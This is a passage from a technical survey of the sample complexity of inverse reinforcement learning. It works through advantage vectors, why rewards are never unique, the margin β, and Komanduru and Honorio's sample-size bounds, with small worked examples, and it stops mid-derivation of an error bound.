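# Sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning in finite Markov decision processes and its extension to continuous state spaces

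## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and what counts as a sample?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who is assumed to act optimally for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and, before that, to the inverse optimal control that Kalman formulated in 1964. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms and the algebra that the later sample-size results build on.

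IRL is attractive when demonstrations are easier to get than a written reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives driving as an example, since most people can drive but few could write down exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself, as when they use IRL to study what motivates mice in a maze.

How much data inverse reinforcement learning needs depends on what it is meant to recover and what counts as a sample. Papers differ on both, so the sample complexities they report are often not comparable.

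### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with n states and |A| actions. An agent in state i picks an action a and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on i and a. For each action a, these probabilities form an n × n matrix Pₐ. Row i, written Pₐ(i), gives the probability of moving from state i to each state, so its entries sum to 1. The agent receives a reward R(i) in state i, and the n rewards form a vector R. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the value of later rewards. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now has a present value of about 0.35.

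A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value V(i) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent who starts in state i and follows the policy forever. The Q-function gives the value of taking some action a first and following the policy only afterwards:

Q(i, a) = R(i) + γPₐ(i)V

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Checking this directly would require comparing |A|ⁿ policies. By Bellman's optimality principle, it is enough to check one-step deviations, because a policy is optimal exactly when the action it chooses in each state has the highest Q-value there.

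Some papers define the model differently. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses no discount, stops the process after H steps (the horizon), and lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state. The next derivation is short because its reward depends only on the state.

### When is the expert's policy optimal?

Suppose the expert takes action 1 in every state, so that P₁ holds the transitions under the expert's policy. The value of that policy satisfies

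V = R + γP₁V, hence V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Now let the agent deviate once, taking action a in state i, and return to the expert's policy afterwards. The deviation loses

Q(i, 1) − Q(i, a) = γ(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))V = γ(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

The immediate reward R(i) has cancelled, since the agent collects it whatever the action. Apart from the leading γ, which does not affect the sign as long as it is positive, what multiplies R is a row vector that depends only on the transitions. This is the advantage vector:

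F(i, a) = (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹

The expert's policy is therefore optimal exactly when F(i, a)R ≥ 0 for every state i and every action a other than 1. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) bases its sample-size analysis on this condition, which comes from Ng and Russell. The condition consists of n(|A| − 1) inequalities, all linear in the unknown reward. If all are strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal policy.

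The matrix (I − γP₁)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so its (i, j) entry is the expected number of visits to state j when the agent starts in state i, with later visits counting for less. The advantage vector F(i, a) therefore lists, for each state, how many more discounted visits the agent is expected to make by taking the expert's action now instead of a. Multiplying F(i, a) by R weights these differences by each state's reward and adds them up.

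Real experts take different actions in different states, but action names carry no information in a finite MDP, so one can relabel the actions in each state to make the expert's choice "action 1". In matrix terms, row i of the new P₁ is row i of the matrix for the action the expert takes in state i, and the old row i of P₁ takes its place in that matrix. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) describes this step as reordering actions and permuting rows. Relabelling changes neither the reward, which does not depend on the action, nor the number of inequalities. The learner must already know the expert's action in every state. The method also relies on the rows being separate lists of numbers, with no requirement that neighbouring rows be similar.

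A two-state example, worked out here, illustrates the condition. Action 1 always leads to state 2, action 2 always leads to state 1, and the expert always takes action 1. Then P₁(i) − P₂(i) = (−1, 1) in both states, and multiplying by the inverse gives F = (−1, 1) again, for any γ. Taking the expert's action instead of the other one means one fewer visit to state 1 and one more to state 2. The condition is therefore R(2) ≥ R(1), and observing the expert for longer would reveal nothing else about the reward.

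### Why the reward is never unique

The zero reward satisfies every inequality for every expert in every MDP. It makes all policies optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour and useless for predicting what the expert will do. Constant rewards are equally useless. Each row of P₁ and of Pₐ sums to 1, so the entries of an advantage vector sum to 0, and its product with a constant vector is 0. Adding a constant to a valid reward therefore gives another valid reward, as does multiplying a valid reward by a positive number or adding two valid rewards.

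Fixing the scale of the reward does not solve this problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the zero reward and prevents rescaling. The constant reward still satisfies the constraints, and they point out that a solver may return it, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

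The reward is even more ambiguous when it can depend on the action. Take any function Φ of the state and add Φ(i) − γPₐ(i)Φ to the reward for taking action a in state i. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in expectation except for the first, so the value of every policy from state i rises by Φ(i) and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to a full description of the changes that do so. Φ has n free values, so the ambiguity has n dimensions even without the slack in the inequalities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping combined with positive rescaling is equivalent to rescaling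 and shifting the total return. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state rules out most choices of Φ, because the added term usually depends on the action, but a constant Φ is still allowed.

None of this is a shortage of data. The ambiguity remains when the learner knows the transitions and the expert's policy perfectly.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

To get a single answer out of the many, Ng and Russell proposed what they called "natural heuristics". Their program looks for the reward that

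maximises Σᵢ minₐ F(i, a)R − c‖R‖₁

subject to F(i, a)R ≥ 0 for all i and all a ≠ 1, and |R(i)| ≤ Rmax for all i.

The minimum is over the actions other than the expert's, so the first term sums over all states the margin by which the expert's action beats the next best one. The second term penalizes the L1 norm of the reward (the sum of its absolute values) with weight c, which pushes most entries to zero. Without the bound Rmax, scaling up R could increase the first term without limit. Standard reformulations turn the minimum and the absolute values into linear constraints, so a linear-programming solver can solve the problem.

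Only the inequalities F(i, a)R ≥ 0 come from the expert, and the designer chooses the rest of the program. Komanduru and Honorio say that the wide gaps and the sparse reward were chosen to give the program a unique solution. In the two-state example, the objective is 2(R(2) − R(1)) − c(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). For any c below 2, the program returns −Rmax for state 1 and +Rmax for state 2. For any c above 2, it returns the zero reward, which it was supposed to avoid, even though the expert's behavior is the same. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a critical penalty, at and above which the zero reward is optimal, and suggest searching for a value just below it. The bound Rmax matters less, since changing it only rescales the reward.

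They also tried the program on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions, where the agent has a 10% chance of moving at random. This gives 256 unknown rewards and 1,024 inequalities. With the full policy and the exact transitions as input, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean identical up to scale), and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's policy optimal under any reward the program returns, so the other 6% are presumably states where the expert's action ties with others for best. The heuristics recovered a reward close to the true one here, but the inequalities don't guarantee that they will.

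Later work chose among the valid rewards in other ways, for instance by maximum margin, by maximum entropy or with a Bayesian prior over rewards. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) distinguish such selection rules from two alternatives. The first is to add information until the reward becomes unique, for example by observing the same expert in several environments. The second is to describe the whole set of valid rewards instead of choosing one.

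### What counts as a sample

In an IRL problem, the environment's transition dynamics and the expert's policy can both be unknown, and data about one may provide little information about the other.

Komanduru and Honorio's learner knows the expert's policy from the start and samples only the environment. It uses these samples to estimate the matrices Pₐ, then computes estimated advantage vectors from them. In their basic estimation proof, a sample is one random next state for a given state and action. A generative model, which is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a next state, supplies such samples. In that proof, m is the number of samples for each state–action pair. With 7 states and 7 actions, there are 49 pairs, so m = 1,000 means 49,000 calls to the simulator.

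Without a simulator that can start from any state, the learner has to collect transitions along trajectories. Lazzati and colleagues call this a forward model. The process starts from a fixed distribution over states, and the learner chooses a policy and observes the states it reaches. States that are hard to reach yield few observations, however long the learner keeps going. Komanduru and Honorio generated trajectories for their experiments from random starting states, with actions drawn uniformly at random. The random actions are essential because an expert who always takes action 1 never shows where action 2 would have led, so expert demonstrations alone cannot determine the advantage vectors, no matter how many there are.

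Other papers sample the expert too. In the set-up of Metelli and colleagues, each query returns a next state and the action the expert takes in the queried state. Bajgar and colleagues note that if the expert is perfectly optimal, seeing each state once is enough to determine an optimal policy, so n states require at most n labels. An expert who sometimes errs has to be asked repeatedly. Bajgar and colleagues also doubt that isolated labels are a natural thing to ask for, since a driver would rather drive for a while in a simulator than annotate many unrelated snapshots.

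An expert who drives for a while produces a whole trajectory. N trajectories of H steps each contain up to NH expert actions, but these are concentrated in states the expert tends to visit, and a state the expert avoids may never appear. Lazzati and colleagues report sample complexity (the number of samples that guarantees success) as a pair, with one entry for expert data and one for exploration of the environment. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats the offline setting, where the learner gets only a fixed set of demonstrations, separately from the online setting, where it can explore the environment and query the expert.

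Metelli et al. and Lazzati et al. prove lower bounds with the same formula in n, |A|, H, ε and δ, but in different units. Metelli et al. count single queries to a generative model, while Lazzati et al. count episodes of H steps. The two teams also aim to recover different targets.

### What counts as success

The weakest goal is to compute, from estimated transitions, one reward vector R̂ that satisfies F(i, a)R̂ ≥ 0 under the true transitions. As stated, R̂ = 0 meets this goal without any data, so sample size matters only once degenerate rewards are excluded. To exclude them, Komanduru and Honorio require R̂ to have a strictly positive product with every estimated advantage vector. They also assume β-separability, meaning that some reward of L1 norm 1 has a product of at least β with every true advantage vector.

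A single valid reward may also lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose door A opens onto a corridor that leads to a treasure, door B opens onto nothing, and an expert picks door A. A reward for reaching the treasure explains the choice, and so does a reward for standing in the corridor. If the treasure is moved behind door B, the first reward makes door B the better choice, while the second still favours door A. This is one reason to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The estimate is good if every reward in the true set is close to some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa, which is a much stricter requirement than finding one valid reward.

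In many applications, the reward is only a means to a policy nearly as good as the expert's. Learning such a policy is called apprenticeship learning. Bajgar and colleagues explain that it can stop earlier than reward learning, because once the learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it need not find out how much worse. If the learner is given the expert's full policy, as in Komanduru and Honorio's analysis, the task is trivial because the learner can copy the expert.

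The last goal is to recover the parameters of the reward, usually the weights in a sum of p known reward features. An optimal expert cannot reveal these, since doubling all the weights changes no decision. An entropy-regularized expert reveals more because it sometimes chooses worse actions. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where the temperature λ sets the amount of randomness, so how often it chooses a worse action shows how much worse that action is. In the two-state example, these choices would reveal R(2) − R(1) if one knows λ and γ, but not the level of either reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, one can identify the reward from such an expert only up to potential shaping and changes in places the expert never visits. To recover the weights, one needs features that cannot express those changes.

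### Reading the guarantees

Samples are random, and an unlucky batch can mislead any method. Guarantees therefore take the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the output is correct", often with a tolerance ε on what counts as correct. Such guarantees are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs would succeed in the long run if each run used fresh samples. The guarantee applies to every problem that meets the assumptions, including the worst one. The required number of samples tends to grow slowly as δ shrinks, because it usually depends on δ through ln(1/δ). Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 0.05% raises that quantity from about 3.0 to 7.6.

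The meaning of δ differs between papers. Komanduru and Honorio, and Metelli and colleagues, treat the underlying problem as fixed and the data as random. The reward or reward set computed from the data is then also random, and δ bounds the probability that it is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues use a Bayesian version in which the probability describes the learner's remaining uncertainty about the reward after seeing the data, so their δ also depends on the prior.

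Sample sizes are usually given in O-notation. m = O(n²) means that m is at most some constant times n² once n is large, Ω(n²) means at least some constant times n², and Θ(n²) means both. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. An upper bound in O gives a number of samples that is enough for a particular method. A lower bound in Ω means that every method needs at least that many samples on some problem in the class.

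Asymptotic notation shows how the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, but it is a poor guide to how many samples to collect because it omits constants. Metelli and colleagues have upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, yet the leading constant is 8 in one and 1/1024 in the other. The omitted constant can also include quantities that an author treats as fixed, often the discount factor γ, and a factor such as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ is 10,000 when γ = 0.9.

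## When does an expert's policy leave room for estimation error?

A learner who estimates the transitions from samples gets the advantage vectors slightly wrong. In some problems this does no harm, and in others no finite number of samples is enough. Komanduru and Honorio explain the difference geometrically. Each advantage vector F(i, a) has n entries, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. A reward R defines a hyperplane through the origin, the set of points whose dot product with R is zero. The expert's policy is optimal for R exactly when no advantage vector lies on the negative side of this hyperplane, so finding a valid reward means finding a hyperplane that meets this condition.

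### Where the origin lies

Whether such a hyperplane exists depends on the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Komanduru and Honorio sort problems into three regimes:

- The origin is inside the hull. The points surround it, so every hyperplane through it has points on both sides, and no informative reward makes the expert's policy optimal.
- The origin is on the edge of the hull. A hyperplane can touch the hull there without cutting through it, but at least one of the points then lies on the hyperplane itself. Valid rewards exist, and under each of them the expert's action ties with another action in some state.
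- The origin is outside the hull. Infinitely many hyperplanes have all the points on one side, and some of them touch none of the points. The rewards that correspond to those make the expert's policy the only optimal one.

Suppose there are two states and two actions, with γ = 0.5. From either state, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and action 2 leads there with probability 0.1. The expert always takes action 1. Then P₁(i) − P₂(i) = (0.8, −0.8) in both states. The two rows of P₁ are identical, so multiplying this vector by P₁ gives zero, and only the first term of the series I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + … contributes. Every advantage vector is therefore (0.8, −0.8), so the hull is that single point and does not contain the origin.

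Now suppose the expert takes action 2 in state 2 instead, so that it tends to stay in its current state. After relabelling, the advantage vectors are about (1.33, −1.33) and (−1.33, 1.33). The origin, which was outside the hull before this change, is now inside it, halfway between the two vectors. State 1 requires R(1) ≥ R(2) and state 2 requires R(2) ≥ R(1), so only constant rewards are left.

The entries of an advantage vector sum to 0, so the points lie in a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, and their hull has no interior in the full n-dimensional space. In the example, the hull is a line segment in a plane. Komanduru and Honorio's description holds if "inside" means inside relative to that subspace, and if the constant reward is an exception to their statement that no nonzero reward is valid.

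By Gordan's theorem, either some reward has a strictly positive product with every point in such a collection, or some weighted average of the points is zero, but not both. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (Ramdas and Peña, 2014) generalizes this theorem. A zero average corresponds to a mixture of deviations whose effects on future visits cancel out. No reward can make every deviation in the mixture lower the expert's return, because the weighted changes in return must sum to zero. For the expert who stays put, the mixture gives equal weight to deviating in state 1 and deviating in state 2.

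### Why the edge case needs infinitely many samples

With two states, the origin can be on the edge only if an advantage vector is zero. With three states, it can be there even if none is zero. In an example with three rooms, A, B and C, each action aims at one room, reaches it with probability 0.8 and ends in each of the other two with probability 0.1. In A and B, the expert aims to stay but could have aimed for the other of the two. In C, it aims for A but could have aimed to stay. The choice in A implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the choice in B implies the reverse, so the two rooms must be worth the same. A reward of 1 in A and B and 0 in C makes the policy optimal, but the expert is then indifferent between its two actions in both A and B.

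The true probability of ending in C is 0.1 for both actions in A and both actions in B, but the estimates will differ slightly. If the estimated probabilities, summed over rooms A and B, are lower for the expert's actions than for the alternatives, the origin is outside the estimated hull and the problem looks easy. If the sum is higher for the expert's actions, the origin is inside and no informative reward fits. More samples make the difference between the sums smaller, but it remains about equally likely to be positive or negative.

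Even when the estimated problem has a solution, that solution is valid under the true transitions only if it gives A and B exactly the same reward. Sampling noise will almost always prevent this. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that problems with the origin on the edge would require infinitely many samples.

That conclusion depends on counting any violated inequality as failure. In the three-room example, the violation shrinks relative to the size of the reward as the estimates improve, so a learner who accepted a small loss could stop after finitely many samples. When the origin is well inside the hull, small errors leave it there, so a learner can correctly conclude from a finite sample that no informative reward exists.

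### The margin β

Komanduru and Honorio restrict their guarantee to problems with the origin outside the hull, and they measure how far outside it is. Formally, a problem is β-separable if some reward R* satisfies

‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F(i, a)R* ≥ β > 0 for every state i and every action a ≠ 1.

The first condition fixes the scale of the reward, since otherwise doubling the reward would double the margin. A problem that satisfies the definition for one β also satisfies it for every smaller positive value, so from here on β means the largest value that satisfies it.

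When the reward depends only on the state, each product is the value the expert would lose by deviating once, divided by γ. β is the smallest of these products over all states and actions, under a reward of L1 norm 1 chosen to make that minimum as large as possible. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 gives the states values of 1.9 and 0.9. Deviating once lowers the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.8, so the expert loses 0.5 × 0.8 × (1.9 − 0.9) = 0.4 in value. Dividing by γ gives β = 0.8. The rewards (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1) achieve the same margin, so R* is not unique, although β is.

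R* need not be the expert's actual reward. β depends only on the transitions, the discount factor and the policy, so it may be large even if the expert's actual reward gives it little reason to prefer one action over another.

A linear program computes β when the transitions are known:

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F(i, a)R ≥ 1 for all i and all a ≠ 1.

The smallest norm that satisfies the constraints is 1/β. If R* has norm 1 and margin β, then R*/β satisfies the constraints and has norm 1/β. No smaller norm is possible, because dividing any reward that satisfies the constraints by its norm gives a reward of norm 1 whose margin is at least the reciprocal of the original norm, and that margin is at most β. Writing each R(i) as the difference of two non-negative variables makes the objective linear. In the two-state example, the constraint is 0.8(R(1) − R(2)) ≥ 1, so the smallest norm is 1.25 and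 β = 1/1.25 = 0.8. If no reward satisfies the constraints, the problem is not separable. Komanduru and Honorio use the same program as their learning method, with estimated advantage vectors in place of the true ones, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) computes β in a similar way for a continuum of states.

β is also the amount of error the problem can absorb before it stops being separable. If every entry of every estimated advantage vector is within ε of the truth, each product with R* changes by at most ε, because the absolute values in R* sum to 1. The estimated problem therefore remains separable whenever ε is below β. This limit is exact. Ramdas and Peña prove that, when one measures rewards by their Euclidean length, the margin equals the distance from the origin to the convex hull. The same argument with the L1 norm gives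 the distance measured by the largest coordinate, so an error of β in the worst direction shifts the hull onto the origin. Getting a reward that is valid under the true transitions takes more accuracy than this, and the sample size in Komanduru and Honorio's bound grows as 1/β².

A learner who doesn't know the transitions can't compute β, but running the program on estimated transitions gives a value within ε of β. If that value is greater than ε, the problem is separable. No finite sample of noisy transitions can establish that β is exactly zero.

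### How β changes with the number of states

A single deviation whose advantage vector has only small entries limits β for the whole problem. When the reward has L1 norm 1, its product with an advantage vector is at most the vector's largest absolute entry, so β cannot exceed the largest absolute entry of each advantage vector. In the two-state example, this upper bound is 0.8, and β reaches it.

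The cap usually falls as the number of states grows, because each action spreads its probability over more of them. If every transition probability is of order 1/n and γ is fixed, the entries of the advantage vectors are also of order 1/n, so β is at most of order 1/n. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives an extreme case in which the expert's action leads to all n states with equal probability. The margin this construction guarantees is at most 1/√(n(n − 1)(n − 2)), which is about 0.069 for 7 states and 0.001 for 100.

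In their 2019 experiments with random transition matrices, Komanduru and Honorio report β ≈ 0.0032 for problems with 5, 7 and 10 states. At the discount factor of 0.1 they give for the 5- and 7-state problems, the least harmful deviation from the expert's policy lowers the value by only about 0.0003, even under the most favourable reward of norm 1. The experiments do not show how β changes with the number of states n, since the reported β is the same at all three sizes.

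β can stay the same as the number of states grows. In an n-state version of the two-state example, action 1 still leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, and both actions spread the remaining probability evenly over the other states. A reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere still gives a margin of 0.8 for any n.

β can also be far below the cap. Consider a corridor in which the expert always steps towards the last state and stays there, the alternative is to stand still (or, in the last state, to step back), and moves never fail. With γ = 0.9, every advantage vector has a largest entry of 1. A reward of 1 at the end gives a margin of 0.43 in a corridor of 10 states but only 0.006 in one of 50, because a distant reward hardly changes the value of a single step. Spreading the reward along the longer corridor helps. Solving the linear program for 50 states gives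 β of about 0.026, still nearly forty times below the cap. The number of states matters here because it sets how far the expert is from what it wants.

### When separability fails

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's paper asked how strong the separability assumption is and how much one loses by considering only problems with the origin outside the hull. In principle, one loses very little if the expert is truly optimal. When its policy is the only optimal one for its actual reward, all the inequalities are strict and the problem is separable, so for an optimal expert separability can fail only if another policy is equally good.

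Most ties do no harm either, because a tie matters only if it occurs under every valid reward. An expert with a constant reward is indifferent between all actions, but if it takes action 1 everywhere in the two-state example, β is still 0.8. The three-room example does have a tie under every valid reward, because the expert breaks its ties inconsistently, staying in A when it is in A and in B when it is in B. If it aimed for A from both rooms, a reward that made A strictly better than B would explain its behaviour, and the problem would be separable.

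The most ordinary failures come from duplicate actions. If two actions have the same transition probabilities in some state and the expert takes one of them, the advantage vector for the other is zero. Its product with any reward is zero, so β is zero for the whole problem, even if every other deviation loses a lot of reward. Komanduru and Honorio exclude this case by assuming that no advantage vector is zero.

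β = 0 arises easily in grid worlds. Suppose the goal is in the north-west corner and the expert stays there by moving into the north wall. Moving into the west wall has the same effect, so β = 0.

The missing inequality would have been harmless, since 0 ≥ 0 holds for every reward, and a designer who knows about the duplicate can delete it. But a learner working from noisy samples estimates two slightly different rows of probabilities. Their difference is only noise, but the linear program requires its product with the reward to be at least 1, so the program returns either a very large reward fitted to the noise or no reward.

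When actions are nearly the same, β is positive but small. If the probabilities of reaching state 1 in the two-state example were 0.51 and 0.49, β would be 0.02, and the factor 1/β² would be 1,600 times larger than before.

Frequent decisions can have a similar effect, because an action held for a hundredth of a second changes little. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the Q-value of every action approaches the value of the state as the time step shrinks. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the action gap as the smallest difference in Q-value between two actions and shows that it shrinks in proportion to the time step. In both results, the reward per step also shrinks with the time step. But β is defined for a reward of fixed norm, so the effect of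 a shorter time step on β depends on the discount factor.

Suppose that each action in a two-state problem has a target state, moves the agent there with probability 0.1 per step, and keeps it there once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, β is 0.53. If the time step is ten times shorter, the probability falls to 0.01, and β falls to 0.09 if γ stays at 0.9. If γ instead rises to 0.9895, which keeps the discount per second the same, β falls only to 0.49. However, γ is then much closer to 1, which amplifies errors in the estimated transitions.

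For an expert who makes mistakes, separability is a much stronger assumption. With two states, the reward determines only which state is better, and this determines the best action in both. Ignoring actions with equal probabilities, only 2 of the |A|² possible policies are therefore separable, or 2 of 100 with ten actions. More states allow more varied rewards. With two actions and n states, all but 2 of the 2ⁿ policies are separable, provided the transitions have no special structure.

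These limits come from making the reward depend only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other makes any deterministic expert policy strictly optimal, but doesn't explain why the expert acts that way. Even action-dependent rewards can't express every pattern of behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers an observer who regards several policies as equally acceptable and all others as worse. In one example with two states and two actions, three of the four policies are acceptable, but every reward that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

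## How many samples are enough in a finite decision process?

To recover a reward from samples, Komanduru and Honorio solve the linear program that gives β, but with advantage vectors F̂(i, a) computed from estimated transition matrices P̂ₐ. Each entry of P̂ₐ is the share of samples in which that transition occurred. The program is

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F̂(i, a)R ≥ 1 for every state i and every action a ≠ 1.

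They call this a one-class L1-regularized support vector machine. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between them. Here the advantage vectors form one group and the origin alone forms the other. The margin is "hard", meaning that every constraint must be satisfied.

The 1 on the right-hand side is arbitrary, since a learner can scale up any reward with strictly positive products until every product is at least 1. This is also why the program minimises the norm. A reward that barely separates the points needs a lot of scaling, which also magnifies the effect of estimation errors.

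### Why an error of β/2 is small enough

Let ε be the largest error in any entry of the estimated advantage vectors. By Hölder's inequality, replacing F by F̂ changes the product with a reward R by at most ε‖R‖₁. The proof uses this bound twice.

It first shows that the program's solution R̂ cannot be large. The reward R* from the definition of separability has norm 1 and true products of at least β, so its estimated products are at least β − ε. If ε is below β, dividing R* by β − ε gives a reward that satisfies all the constraints and has norm 1/(β − ε). The program returns the smallest reward that satisfies them, so

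‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).

Going back from the estimated vectors to the true ones then gives

F(i, a)R̂ ≥ F̂(i, a)R̂ − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε).

The right-hand side is non-negative exactly when ε ≤ β/2. The expert's policy is then optimal for R̂ under the true transitions, even though the learner has no direct access to them. In the two-state example, β = 0.8, so the expert's policy is still optimal with errors of up to 0.4.

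When the error ε is exactly β/2, the proof does not rule out a tie between the expert's action and another. Komanduru and Honorio's general version guarantees true products of at least c, for any c between 0 and 1, when ε ≤ β(1 − c)/(2 − c). Any c above zero makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. Choosing c = 1/2 lowers the permitted error from β/2 to β/3, which requires 2.25 times as many samples because the sample size grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

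### How transition errors spread

The number of samples needed depends on how accurate the transition probabilities estimated from them must be. Let η be the largest error in any estimated transition probability. The required accuracy is hard to determine because the inverse (I − γP₁)⁻¹ contains every power of P₁, so an error in one probability affects the predicted visits at all later steps.

Take the second power first. Its error splits into two parts:

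P̂₁² − P₁² = P̂₁(P̂₁ − P₁) + (P̂₁ − P₁)P₁

Each entry of the first part is a weighted average of errors, so it is at most η. Each entry of the second part combines a whole row of n errors, and Komanduru and Honorio bound it by nη. Every further power adds another nη, so the error in the k-th power is at most ((k − 1)n + 1)η. Summing over all powers with their discounts, they get

ε ≤ 2η((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

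The printed proof has two minor errors in the first term of the series. The bound on one piece is too small (it is negative for n above 1) and the bound on another is too large by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the result is correct.

With two states and γ = 0.5, the formula multiplies transition errors by 12. To keep ε below 0.4, every transition probability must therefore be accurate to within about 0.033.

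### From samples to transition probabilities

With a generative model, the learner draws m next states for each state–action pair. Komanduru and Honorio apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which controls a whole cumulative distribution at once. The probability that the estimated cumulative distribution is off by more than t anywhere is at most 2exp(−2mt²). A single transition probability is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative values, so its error is at most 2t. Setting t = η/2 and adding up the failure probabilities of the n states gives, for one action,

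m ≥ (2/η²) ln(2n/δ).

A method that looks cruder always needs less than half as many samples. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each of the n² entries separately and adds up the failure probabilities, which requires (1/(2η²)) ln(2n²/δ) samples.

Their main theorem assumes less than a simulator. The learner always begins in the same state, takes action 1 and lands in a random state, then takes the action it wants to study and records where that leads. The theorem requires this first step to reach every state with probability at least α. A run is informative about a particular state only if it lands there, so the number of runs rises by a factor of about 1/α:

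m ≥ (4/(αη²)) ln(4n|A|/δ).

In the proof, m is the number of runs for each action, so the total is m|A|. The proof also requires m ≥ (2/α²) ln(2n|A|/δ) so that the learner visits every state often enough, but the theorem omits this condition. The omission is harmless as long as η² ≤ 2α.

### The theorem and its hidden factors

The three steps fit together as follows. The advantage vectors must be accurate to β/2, so the transition probabilities must be accurate to β(1 − γ)²/(4((n − 1)γ + 1)). Putting this value of η into the last formula gives Theorem 5.2 in Komanduru and Honorio's preprint. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program returns a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal if

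m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · ln(4n|A|/δ).

The preprint's abstract summarises this as O(n² log(n|A|)), and its discussion section adds back the factor 1/β². Both omit α, which depends on n. The probabilities of reaching the n states in one step sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/n, and 1/α is at least n. For fixed β and γ, the number of runs per action therefore grows at least as fast as n³.

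With a simulator, the total number of samples is still of order n³|A|, up to logarithms. The simulator removes α from the formula, but the learner then has to draw samples in each of the n states separately. The factor 1/α accounts for the extra samples needed to cover all n states from a single starting point.

β may shrink as n grows, too. When transitions spread over all n states and β falls as 1/n, 1/β² contributes another n², and the total in Theorem 5.2 grows at least as n⁵|A|.

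The conference version of the paper replaces n² with d², where d is the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of a transition matrix. On a grid where an action can lead to at most five cells, d is 5 regardless of the grid's size. The reasoning is sound because a transition with zero probability never appears in the samples, so its estimated probability is exactly zero and a row contains at most d errors. But the theorem still requires that the starting state can reach every state in one step. The starting state's row therefore has n non-zero entries, so d equals n and the bound doesn't improve. The sparse bound does help a learner that has a simulator or whose runs start in randomly chosen states.

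### A factor of n² that comes from the proof

Much of the growth with n comes from the inequality that bounds a row of n errors by nη. This bound allows all the errors in the row to have the maximum size and the same sign. But most of the errors are well below the maximum, and they sum to zero because the true and estimated probabilities each sum to 1.

The following bound, worked out here, avoids that step. Write M for (I − γP₁)⁻¹ and M̂ for its estimate. Multiplying out confirms that

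M̂ − M = γM̂(P̂₁ − P₁)M,

and the error in an advantage vector is therefore

F̂(i, a) − F(i, a) = [(P̂₁(i) − P₁(i)) − (P̂ₐ(i) − Pₐ(i))]M + γ(P̂₁(i) − P̂ₐ(i))M̂(P̂₁ − P₁)M.

Transition errors now appear only in products of the form (P̂ₐ − Pₐ)M. Let g be the largest entry of any such product, for any action. The first term is at most 2g. In the second, the absolute values in the row vector (P̂₁(i) − P̂ₐ(i))M̂ sum to at most 2/(1 − γ), so the term is at most 2γg/(1 − γ). Together they give

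ε ≤ 2g/(1 − γ).

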